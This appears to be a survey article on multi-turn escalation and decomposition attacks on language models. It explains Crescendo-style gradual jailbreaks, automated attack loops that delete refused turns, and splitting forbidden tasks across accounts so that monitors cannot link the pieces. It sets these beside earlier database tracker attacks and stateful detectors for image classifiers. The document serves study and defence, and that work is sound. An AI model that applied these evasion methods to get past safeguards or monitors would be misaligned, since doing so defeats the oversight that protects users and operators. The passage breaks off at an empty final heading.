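# Multi-turn and decomposition attacks on language models in which no single message is harmful

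## What the attacks are and why judging one message at a time misses them

A decomposition attack gets a large language model to help with a forbidden task by splitting the task into requests that are each acceptable alone. The attacker then combines the answers outside the model. In a related family of attacks, the attacker works within a single conversation, moving in small steps towards an answer that the model would have refused at the start. Most safeguards can miss both kinds of attack because they judge one message, or one message with its reply, while the harm depends on how the messages combine.

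Companies that run language models now plan for these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, lists among cyberattack threats a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow.

### How a chat service decides what to answer

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) says that a deployed model typically has two layers of defence. The first is safety training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests so that it refuses direct ones on its own. People keep finding phrasings that get past this training, so operators add an external monitor, a separate classifier that reads the traffic and can block it. In the simplest version, an input filter checks the user's prompt before the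 model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals and similar classifiers, plus offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live exchange.

Some filters now judge slightly more than one message at a time. An answer can look harmless until one reads the question, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges an answer together with its prompt.

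Filters also have to let through all but a small fraction of harmless traffic, because a filter that refuses everything stops all misuse but is useless. The relevant measure is therefore how much misuse a filter catches at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of benign requests or conversations that it blocks or flags.

### The permissible set

There is an assumption behind all this, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, wrote it down as a formula. Take all the strings of text that a model could read or write. The provider marks out a set $P$ of permissible ones. A filter is then a function $f$ that passes a string $x$ if it belongs to $P$ and otherwise substitutes some permissible string $x'$, for instance a refusal:

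$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise, with } x' \in P \end{cases}$$

On this view, a system is safe if every output is in $P$. Real filters misjudge which outputs are in $P$, and much research on jailbreaks (tricks that make a model give a forbidden answer) is about those mistakes.

The usual way of scoring attacks uses the same idea, except that the verdict may depend on the question. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines $T_q$ as the set of forbidden answers to a query $q$. The attacker scores 1 if the model's answer $a$ is in $T_q$ and 0 otherwise, and the model counts as secure if the score is 0 for every possible pair of query and answer. Most attack success rates in jailbreak papers are calculated in this way, as the share of attempts in which the model returned something explicitly forbidden. Like the check of strings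 against $P$, the check of answers against $T_q$ applies to one item at a time.

### A task in three pieces

Suppose a protected task needs three pieces, A, B and C, each a unit of information or working software with everyday uses. A student asks for A, a shopkeeper asks for B, and an engineer asks for C. None of them can do harm with one piece, because the harm requires all three. A fourth person asks for A, B and C, saves the answers, and then has everything the task needs.

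Even a perfect filter, one that never errs about membership in $P$, would let this attack through. The separate answers containing A, B and C are all in $P$, so $f$ returns each one unchanged. The filter would refuse a request for the assembled result, since that string lies outside $P$, but the attacker assembles the pieces himself and never has to ask for it. No choice of which strings to admit can express this harm, because $P$ is a collection of single strings and the harm belongs to a set of answers that one person holds. The provider could remove A from $P$, which would protect the task but also deny A to the student.

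Pramod and colleagues give the general definition. An attacker with a harmful goal $h$ writes requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ such that

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

or in words, the requests together accomplish the goal and none of them does so individually. Three pieces is on the small side. The harmful tasks in their benchmark split into between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. In another benchmark, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) by Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, the mean is six. These researchers tested whether the subtasks looked benign by showing each one to three safety classifiers while withholding the parent task and the neighbouring subtasks, which is exactly the view that a single-message filter has.

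Not every forbidden task can be split up this way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, count a task only if the protected service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own weaker model cannot do it unaided, and every request would pass a filter that saw nothing else. The second condition excludes tasks for which the attacker would not need the service, and the third excludes those an ordinary filter could catch. They screened 491 synthetic programming tasks from computer security, all of which the service refused, and 262 qualified. The rest failed because the pieces, or the program assembled from them, did not work when run. Decomposition therefore worked on only slightly more than half of these tasks, but that is enough for an attacker who can choose the task.

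### Gradual jailbreaks and real decomposition

People use "multi-turn attack" both for attacks that a perfect filter on single exchanges would have stopped and for attacks that it would have missed.

A multi-turn escalation attack opens with harmless questions and ends in an answer that the model should not have given. The best-known example is Crescendo. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) summarises it as an attack that escalates through innocuous-looking requests and reaches the harmful content only after building up enough shared context. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety for Japanese language models, includes a sample conversation that escalates over three turns. The first request is benign, and the model's answer scores 10 out of 10 for safety. The second message shifts the framing towards something ethically ambiguous. The third is openly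 harmful, and the model complies with an answer that scores 1.

Escalation is a jailbreak carried out gradually, with early turns that prepare for the final request. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes intermediate turns that are harmless on their own but help the attack succeed, and trains a defending model to intervene at that stage. The last prompt may also look harmless by itself if it only refers back to what the model has already written, so an input filter can miss it. But the final answer still lies outside $P$, so an output filter that made no errors would catch it without any memory of the conversation.

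In decomposition within one conversation, the attacker asks for A, B and C in turn and then ends the conversation. No single prompt or answer violates any rule. But because all three requests are in one transcript, a monitor that read it in full could notice that they add up to the protected task.

Whether an attack is a decomposition attack or a jailbreak depends on who combines the pieces. If the attacker asks the model to join A, B and C, the transcript ends with a forbidden string and the attack is a jailbreak. The same applies to what Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* calls reconstruction attacks, where the attacker scatters a harmful query in benign-looking segments through, say, a codebase, and has the model reassemble and answer it. This resembles decomposition, but the model reassembles the pieces, so a filter can judge its reply. Attacks on agents, which are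 models that act through software tools, are harder to classify because an agent working through the requests may carry out the harmful act itself. Pramod and colleagues therefore label the point at which the agent first commits to anything harmful, rather than relying on the user's messages to locate the harm.

Decomposition can also span sessions, accounts or models. The attacker asks for A today, for B next week from another account, and for C from a different company's model. Glukhov and colleagues called such attacks mosaic prompts in 2023. The operators behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also broke their work into innocent-looking tasks. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak because each request is benign on its own, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

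Decomposition attacks are much harder to detect when the requests are spread out. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, report that a standard monitor, at modest false-positive rates, essentially always caught decomposition attacks that ran in sequence, but caught their distributed version only 20% of the time. They built the distributed attack themselves, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the monitor would catch real attackers.

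Only the two kinds of decomposition, within a conversation and across several, fully fit the description "no single query or response is violating". A success rate that counts forbidden answers would therefore be zero for a decomposition attack that worked perfectly. Similarly, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real gain in robustness, but it doesn't cover attackers who ask only for permitted pieces, because they never send such requests.

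### Why a better filter does not settle it

Better filters may catch more escalation attacks, since these produce a forbidden answer that a classifier can detect. Decomposition is harder to filter because an attacker's request for one harmless piece of information can use the same words as a student's. When it does, even a better classifier can't tell the two requests apart from the text.

A safeguard is stateless if it bases each decision on the current request or exchange alone. If the attacker words requests for A the way ordinary users do, a stateless safeguard will, on average, block the same share of the attacker's requests as of theirs. If it blocks 1% of requests for each piece, independently, the attacker gets all three on the first try with probability $0.99^3$, about 97%, and can ask again after a refusal. If it blocks half, the attacker's chance on one try falls to 12.5%, but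 the safeguard also refuses half of the students, shopkeepers and engineers who ask for those pieces.

Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing attack requests with matched controls, which are benign requests for the same piece from users who will not combine it with the others. They measured how well various scores separated the two groups, using the chance that a randomly picked attack request scores higher than a randomly picked control, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Granite Guardian, an off-the-shelf safety classifier that reads only the current request, reached 0.66, but only because every matched control began with the same 162-character template, which the attack requests lacked. With the template deleted, the value fell to 0.4987. The classifier could still distinguish requests for pieces from unrelated traffic to some extent (0.72), so it detected something about what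 users were asking for but not what they would do with it.

The result follows partly from the study's design, because the controls are the attack requests rewritten in innocent settings, and Sun and colleagues concede that deleting the template does not establish how natural traffic would behave. Real attackers may not word their requests the way real students do, but they have every reason to, and it seems easy enough, since variants that the attacker's own model wrote got lower suspicion scores than the controls. Granite Guardian did no better as a working filter. With a threshold chosen to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests, it blocked nearly the full 0.5% of unrelated requests and none of the controls, and the attacker still got every piece of every task.

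The argument depends on ordinary demand for C. If few people have an innocent use for C, the provider can block the attack by refusing C to everyone, and will turn away few legitimate users. How often real tasks depend on such a request is an open question. Public collections of chat traffic do not record who pools answers with whom, so Sun and colleagues had to construct their traffic and could not observe how common these attacks are.

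The attacker differs from the student in what else they have received, and a safeguard can use that difference only if it keeps a record. A stateful monitor takes earlier requests into account, whether they came from the same conversation or from others. If it has logged that an account has already received A and B, it can refuse C to that account while still providing C to the engineer. Deployed services have started to move in this direction. OpenAI describes a "safety context" that combines safety signals across conversations, and it has expanded what its monitoring systems take in for users it considers high-risk.

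A record of past requests helps only to the extent that it links a person's requests across accounts. If one person sends A, B and C from three accounts, each account's history contains one piece, as it would if three strangers had sent them. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, the linkable group (the requests a service can tell belong together) no longer matches the access coalition (the party that receives the answers and can combine them).

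## The same problem in statistical databases and early machine-learning security

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s. A census office or a hospital wants to release counts, sums and averages about groups of people while keeping each person's record secret. No single statistic reveals a person's record, but each contains traces of the records behind it, as Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, and someone who correlates enough statistics can infer a fact about one person.

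Ordinary access controls, which decide who may read which data, do not help here, because the questioner is allowed to see every answer he gets. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* lists inference controls as a separate kind of safeguard, directed at "carefully designed sequences of statistical queries". Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) complained in *Secure Databases* that even the sophisticated access controls of their day had "no notion of a history of information already given out", which made them stateless in the previous section's sense.

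### The tracker

Take an invented college with eight employees. Salaries are in thousands of dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | F | Physics | 62 |
| Ben | M | Physics | 55 |
| Carla | F | History | 48 |
| David | M | History | 51 |
| Eva | F | History | 57 |
| Farid | M | Physics | 70 |
| Grace | F | Law | 66 |
| Hugo | M | Law | 59 |

Users cannot see the table and can only ask for a group's size or total salary. Ana is the only woman in Physics, so the total for "women in Physics" would reveal her salary. To prevent this, the database refuses queries about groups smaller than some minimum $k$. It also has to refuse queries about very large groups, since subtracting the total for everyone except Ana from the total for everyone would also give her salary. With $n$ records, it answers only when the group has between $k$ and $n-k$ members. Here $n = 8$,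 so if $k = 2$, the group must have two to six members.

A questioner who wants Ana's salary asks for two permitted totals:

- all women (four people): $62 + 48 + 57 + 66 = 233$
- all women outside Physics (three people): $48 + 57 + 66 = 171$

The difference is 62, which is Ana's salary. The groups have four and three members, so the difference belongs to one person.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, call the second group a tracker, because it lets the questioner track down someone the database will not discuss. They credit this version to Schlörer. It needs a new tracker for each victim, and their own contribution was a general tracker that works on everybody. Any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members will do. Write $\bar{T}$ for everyone outside $T$, and $q$ for the total salary of a group. For any group $C$ that is too small to query,

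$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(T) - q(\bar{T}).$$

The first two terms together count everybody once and the members of $C$ a second time, so subtracting everybody leaves $C$. In the example, $T$ can be the four women. To find the salary of Hugo, the only man in Law, the questioner asks for the total salaries of the women plus Hugo (292), the men plus Hugo (235, the same as the men, since he is one of them), the women (233) and the men (235). Hugo's salary is $292 + 235 - 233 - 235 = 59$, and no query covered fewer than four people.

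Raising $k$ does not help much. General trackers exist only while $k$ is at most a quarter of $n$, but a pair of trackers used together works until $k$ passes a third of $n$, and trackers for particular people usually exist even beyond that. If the college set $k = 3$, it would rule out both the general tracker and the pair, but Ana's salary would still leak because the two sums that expose it cover four and three people. When $k$ is close to half of $n$, the database can answer almost no queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that such severe limits would make the database useless for statistics without securing its records.

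Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. A questioner who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker within $2^{10} = 1024$ queries. A database with more varied people has more useful statistics and is also more likely to have a tracker.

### Auditing each user's history

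A more direct remedy is to keep a record of the answers each user has received. An auditor can treat every answered sum as an equation in eight unknown salaries. Before answering a new query, it checks whether the new equation, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal any single salary. Once a user has the total for all women, the auditor refuses to give him the total for women outside Physics. This stops every attack that one user can make by adding and subtracting totals, including trackers nobody has thought of.

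Two users can defeat an audit of each user's query history by pooling their answers. One asks for the sum over all women, and the other asks for the sum over women outside Physics. Each history contains a single harmless sum, but the difference between them is the sum for women in Physics. The access coalition, meaning the users who share answers, is again larger than the linkable group, meaning the users whose queries the auditor can connect.

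The database could merge all histories and treat its users as one person. Users would then gain nothing by pooling their answers, but an honest researcher who needs the total for women outside Physics would be refused because a stranger had once asked for the total for all women. The database would also run out of new answers it could give. For eight people, it could release at most seven sums that cannot be derived from one another, since an eighth would determine every salary.

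Audits also don't cover what users know from other sources. Suppose Ben's first query asks for the total salary of men in Physics. The database allows the query because the group has two members, and it returns 125. Ben subtracts his own salary of 55 and learns that Farid earns 70.

### Noise with a budget

Denning and colleagues also mentioned giving inexact answers by distorting the data, distorting the responses or computing each statistic on a random sample. If each total is off by a random amount, the difference between two totals is Ana's salary plus two errors. But if the errors are new each time, a user can repeat a query and average them away, so they protect Ana only if the number of answers is limited.

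Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, makes that limit precise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the randomised procedure that answers a query. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

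When $\varepsilon$ is small, any answer is almost equally likely whatever Ana's record contains, so nobody can infer much about her from it. Suppose the database answers two queries with independent noise, with privacy losses of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The probability of a pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the two factors multiply to $e^{\varepsilon_1}e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$. Privacy losses therefore add up over queries. This property, called composition, lets the administrator set a total budget and stop answering when the losses reach it.

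This protection makes answers less accurate. If no salary exceeds $100,000, one person can change a total by at most that much, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of $100,000 divided by $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 1 for a single query, the average error is $100,000, which is too large for the women's total of $233,000 to be useful. An employer with 10,000 staff and the same mean salary has a payroll of $585 million, so the same error is about 0.02%. If the employer spreads the budget evenly over a hundred queries, the average error of each rises to $10 million, or 1.7%. Denning and colleagues had already noted that large databases are easier to protect than small ones.

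A single budget for all users also protects against collusion, since ten people who pool their answers learn no more than one person could by asking every question alone. But a busy service would soon exhaust a shared budget. If each account has its own budget instead, ten colluding accounts get ten times the permitted loss.

Glukhov and colleagues adapt differential privacy to language-model safety by bounding the total information a model's answers may leak. They compare filters on single answers to early attempts to anonymise data by deleting names, which failed because a rare combination of other attributes could still identify a person. The analogy describes the attack well but is less encouraging about the remedy, because a researcher who wants an average can tolerate a 1% error, whereas an engineer who asks a language model for one piece of a larger task needs that piece to work.

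### The aggregation problem

A version of the problem that involves no arithmetic arises with classified records. In the textbook example, an intelligence agency may give out any one employee's telephone number, but it keeps the complete directory secret because the directory reveals the agency's size and structure. Database researchers call this the aggregation problem. It resembles the three-piece task more closely than the salary example does, because no single directory entry contains the secret, whereas Ana's salary is in one record that the database could lock.

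The agency can classify the directory at a higher level than its entries, but someone can still collect the entries one at a time. It can limit how many entries each reader gets, but this fails when readers pool them. If it classifies every entry, nobody can look up a colleague's number.

### Attackers who probe a classifier

Early researchers on machine-learning security also considered attackers who send many inputs. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many test messages a spammer must send through a filter to find the least altered version of an advertisement that gets past it. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues distinguished attackers who tamper with a system's training data from those who only probe the trained system, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Barreno and colleagues later used this taxonomy to work out attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

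The harm in this work was still usually a single misclassified item, such as one spam message in an inbox, so probing a classifier resembles a gradual jailbreak more than decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues nevertheless group the search for such errors with other attacks by inference, because the queries themselves do no damage and only leak information about the classifier.

### Stateful detection for image classifiers

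An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. Attackers who cannot inspect the classifier can make one by submitting thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and seeing how the label changes. By 2019, most published defences against adversarial examples had proved seriously flawed, and they all judged one image at a time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for the series of similar queries instead. Its detector is the first direct predecessor of today's stateful monitors.

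The detector keeps a history of each user's queries. It doesn't store the images. A neural network $E$ turns each one into a list of 256 numbers, with training that puts pictures that look alike close together, even after a small rotation or a change in brightness. For each new image $x$, the detector finds the 50 nearest entries $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ in that user's history and computes the average distance

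$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2 .$$

If $d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if they arrived in random order. The false-positive rate for honest traffic could be higher, since real users may well upload many photos of the same dog.

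Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against the detector, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377, and the attacker lost an account with each detection. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with a method they call query blinding, which disguises each query so that it looks less like the others while its label remains informative. The best version succeeded in 76% of attempts and still triggered 97 detections per adversarial image. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account who wanted to avoid every detection would need more than a year. An attacker can escape the detector altogether by building the image on his own model and submitting only the finished image, because the service then never receives the series of similar queries that the detector looks for.

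The defence becomes weaker as accounts become cheaper. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers hold many accounts and found that the 2019 detector flagged under 2% of an attack's queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything and starts over after each detection, so it can catch at most one query in 51. Attackers who kept querying after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight compares each query with those of all users and rejects near-duplicates without banning anyone, so new accounts don't help the attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of persistent attackers to zero.

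More efficient attacks then made the older detector easier to beat. Those in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) needed between 2 and 21 accounts. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 97, because some of the attacks had access to the classifier's confidence scores or needed only to produce any wrong label.

Feng and colleagues also broke Blacklight without using extra accounts, by making the queries less similar to one another. This raised the best attacks' success rates from almost zero to almost 100% against Blacklight and three other stateful defences, and the additional queries cost the attacker about $1 to $18. Tightening Blacklight to catch less similar queries raised its per-image false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically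 Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off mathematically and derived upper limits on detection for a general class of such defences.

Attackers on image classifiers search using near-duplicate queries, so they have to work to make those queries dissimilar. The requests in a decomposition attack can be about quite different things from the start, so a detector that measures similarity may miss them even if they all come from one account. To catch them, a monitor needs some knowledge of the task so that it can recognise how the different requests fit together.

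## Gradual escalation within one conversation

Requests are easiest to connect when they are in one conversation, because the model reads them all. Escalation attacks exploit this by using earlier messages to change how the model responds to later ones.

### Why the same question can get a different answer later

A language model keeps no memory between messages. Each time the user writes, the service gives the model the whole transcript so far, and the model continues it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the answer at turn $t$ as

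$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the user's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ contains all earlier messages and answers. A refusal is one possible continuation, and its probability depends on $H_{t-1}$ as well as on $q_t$. A model may therefore refuse a question that opens a conversation and answer the same question four turns in.

Much of $H_{t-1}$ is the model's own writing. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo and attributes its success to models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The paper illustrates this with a mild task, getting LLaMA-2 70b to write a paragraph containing a swear word in three questions. It measures compliance as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot". The third question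 had a 99.9% chance of success after the first two questions and their answers, but only 17.3% without the first question. A variant that named the word, instead of referring back to the model's own text, had less than a 1% chance even with the full history.

They also fed the model its previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose as sentences accumulated, and it still reached 100% after they deleted the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. The increase stalled only where the model's answer had described the word as controversial. All of this comes from one example on one old model, so it shows how the mechanism can work but not how strong it usually is.

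Training may leave models vulnerable to gradual escalation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, point out that developers frequently do refusal training on short, single-turn conversations.

### The loop in an automated attack

An automated attack uses a second language model as a judge. After each answer, the judge scores how close the answer comes to the harmful goal, and the attacker's program decides whether to move on, reword the message, go back or stop. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, describe a typical rule, under which the program advances at turn $i$ only if the score $s_i$ beats every earlier one:

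$$s_i > \max(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The attack succeeds when the judge gives the highest possible score. Until then, each exchange may look benign.

In Crescendo's automated version, the program also removes refused questions from the conversation, much as a user can edit a message in a chat window. The model then continues a transcript that contains no refusals, while the attacker keeps a record of what failed. A successful conversation can therefore have far fewer turns than the number of messages the attacker sent.

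The attack depends on feedback from a judge, which estimates from the model's answers how far the attack has progressed. Gong and colleagues built a defence that rewords the answers, keeping their meaning, to make these estimates inaccurate. In a test on GPT-4o, rewording only the first answer substantially reduced the success of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack run by several cooperating language models.

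### Crescendo and the human red teamers

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, trying ten tasks on each of seven chat systems with at most four attempts per combination. It failed on only one of the 70 combinations. They then automated it, with GPT-4 writing the messages and judging the answers, and tested it on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. They ran each request ten times independently, with up to ten rounds per run. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and 98% of requests succeeded at least once. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The best rival method succeeded in 40.0% of runs against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro.

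Li and colleagues had experienced human red teamers, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses, chat with Llama 3 8B under four published defences. Up to three people separately tried each of 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, another public collection, and each person had 30 minutes per task. A reviewer and a GPT-4o classifier checked the claimed successes. On three of the defences, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined result of six automated single-turn attacks. On the fourth, their success rate was 70.4%, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks.

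The dataset has 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts. Of the successes on HarmBench tasks, 91.6% took more than one turn, but not all of these were gradual escalations. The red teamers could choose their main tactic from a list of seven, which included disguised text and plain requests as well as a series of harmless-looking turns. They could also send as many messages as time allowed, and Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks.

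### How much depends on budget and judge

Papers on later attacks reported higher success rates than Crescendo's, but usually used their own budgets and judges. Zhang and colleagues reran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench tasks, first in their original configurations and then under common conditions. The table shows the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

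| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges agree | At most 10 messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second. On the three older models in the study, it came first under the strict conditions, with 67.3% against GPT-4o. The drop to 18.3% against GPT-5 suggests that newer systems resist escalation better, though OpenAI's safety classifiers may also have contributed. Stronger attacks are possible, since Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into one that beat both on 19 of 21 models.

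### MultiBreak

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) published 10,389 scripted attack conversations of two to six user messages each, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They collected goals from existing datasets and trained language models to turn each goal into a series of messages. They tried each series on several open models and kept it if judges counted at least 75% of the results as harmful. If the results were mixed, another model reworded the series for a second try. They then trained the message-writing models on the series they had kept and repeated the process.

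The messages in MultiBreak do not change in response to the victim model's answers. The researchers used feedback earlier, to select the conversations, so a high success rate on MultiBreak partly reflects that selection. GPT-4.1-mini was not used in the selection, but it still gave a harmful answer to 74.8% of the conversations on the first try according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and to 80.4% according to GPT-4o-mini.

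Song and colleagues also compared each group of conversations with single-turn attacks on the same goals, written by a separate system, ADV-LLM. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. They then compared single messages with six-turn conversations in the five categories of harm where single messages did worst. The largest increase in success rate was 44.8 percentage points.

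The 44.8-point increase shows that single-turn tests can make a category look safer than it is, but it does not measure how much the five extra turns add. The comparison keeps the victim models, the judges and the number of tries fixed, but different systems wrote the single messages and the conversations, and Song and colleagues describe selection for success only for the conversations. The increase is also the largest of five in categories chosen because single messages did badly there, and extreme results like these tend to shrink on a second measurement.

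In a smaller test that avoids the selection, Song and colleagues had their generators write conversations for 50 new goals and kept the failed conversations as well as the successful ones. Depending on the victim model, single messages succeeded 8% to 14% of the time and conversations of two to six turns 15% to 21%, a gain of 3 to 13 points. Conversations of seven to ten turns did slightly better on two models and worse on the third. The gains may not come from conversation alone, since the single messages were the original requests, while the conversations came from generators trained to write attacks.

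### Conversation or repetition?

A ten-turn attack gives the attacker up to ten chances to get a harmful answer, while a single-turn attack may get one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking again sometimes works by itself. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and credits the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But five independent tries at 35% each would produce at least one success 88% of the time. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo against circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attacks, while other researchers had found an average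 of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. Each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and twenty independent tries at 3.8% each would produce at least one success 54% of the time.

These matches do not prove that repetition explains the results. The formula assumes that every task is equally easy. In practice, a model that firmly refuses a task is likely to refuse it again, so repetition would achieve less than the formula predicts. Many single-turn attacks also already include repeated tries in each scored attempt. But the calculation shows that gaps of this size can arise even if conversation has no effect.

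Other results show directly how much retries can raise the success rate. Song and colleagues replayed conversations from the human dataset on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Llama Guard agreed best with human graders. The success rate rose from 48.8% on the first try to 77.5% within ten tries, with no change to the user's messages. In the Crescendo experiments, a single-turn method that packs many examples into one long prompt succeeded in 37% of runs against GPT-4, but it succeeded at least once in ten runs on 86% of requests. Russinovich and colleagues also listed the fewest turns that Crescendo needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. In 13 of the 75 combinations, the minimum was one turn, so the attack had succeeded without a multi-turn conversation.

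The experiment with the swear word is the best evidence against the objection. The last question was the same each time and only the history changed, yet the chance of compliance ranged from 17.3% to 99.9%. Repetition cannot explain that difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that Crescendo hardly depends on a large budget. When they cut the budget from as many as 50 messages to at most ten and forbade restarts, Crescendo's success rate on the four models changed by between −3 and +5 points, while ActorBreaker's fell by 20 to 36. However, they compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, and the smaller budget still allowed more than one message.

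Feedback from the model is a separate advantage that single-turn attackers can also have. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each failure without showing the victim model its earlier attempts. Crescendo's success rate per run was 16 percentage points higher than PAIR's against GPT-4 and 50 points higher against Gemini Pro, which suggests that the visible history helps. However, Russinovich and colleagues matched the number of runs but not the number of messages within each run.

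A fair test also has to match those. *Not All Turns Matter* approximately matches them by allowing PAIR five queries and multi-turn attacks five turns. *SoK* (2026) adds a control conversation of similar length that does not build towards the harmful goal, to test whether the order of the turns matters or only their number.

Repetition could therefore account for a large part of the published advantage, although the history clearly matters in at least some cases. The balance affects the choice of defence, because a limit on retries would weaken an attack that works mainly by asking again but would do less against one that needs only a short build-up. Build-ups can be short. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, the 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.13 user messages.

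### What an output filter can catch

Nearly all of these success rates count answers that a judge found harmful, and such a judge can also be used to filter a model's output. A service that ran Llama Guard on every exchange would block every MultiBreak answer that Llama Guard scored as a success. It would also block some harmless answers. In a sample of MultiBreak conversations, Llama Guard flagged none of the GPT-4.1-mini answers that human graders considered harmless, but it flagged 18% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 60% of those from a small DeepSeek model. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, since every conversation in the sample pursued a harmful goal.

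In two of Crescendo's 69 successful manual attacks, the model wrote the forbidden text, but Google's filter on the finished answer caught it. Li and colleagues used no such filters, so their results measure the resistance of the models alone, not of a complete service.

Filters that read only the user's messages have less evidence of an attack. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested a detector that scores user messages by their effect on a model's internal gradients. When scoring one message at a time, the detector separated successful Crescendo attacks from ordinary conversations no better than chance. When scoring longer stretches, it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations.

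An output filter can still miss a final answer that violates policy. Russinovich and colleagues name misinformation as a difficult case, because a filter would have to identify which claims are false. An answer may also make sense only with the earlier turns. If the answer is "use the second one, but twice as much", a filter given only the last exchange cannot identify what it refers to, although a classifier given the whole conversation might. With agents, the filter has to act before the model's output triggers an action, since blocking the text afterwards does not restore a deleted file.

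Some conversations contain no violating answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model may refuse the final request after it has already given useful information. For example, a user who already has A and B might ask for the complete protected task and be refused. A judge that reads the last answer would record a failed attack, although the user can still ask for C and finish the task himself.

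## How a forbidden answer is assembled from permitted ones

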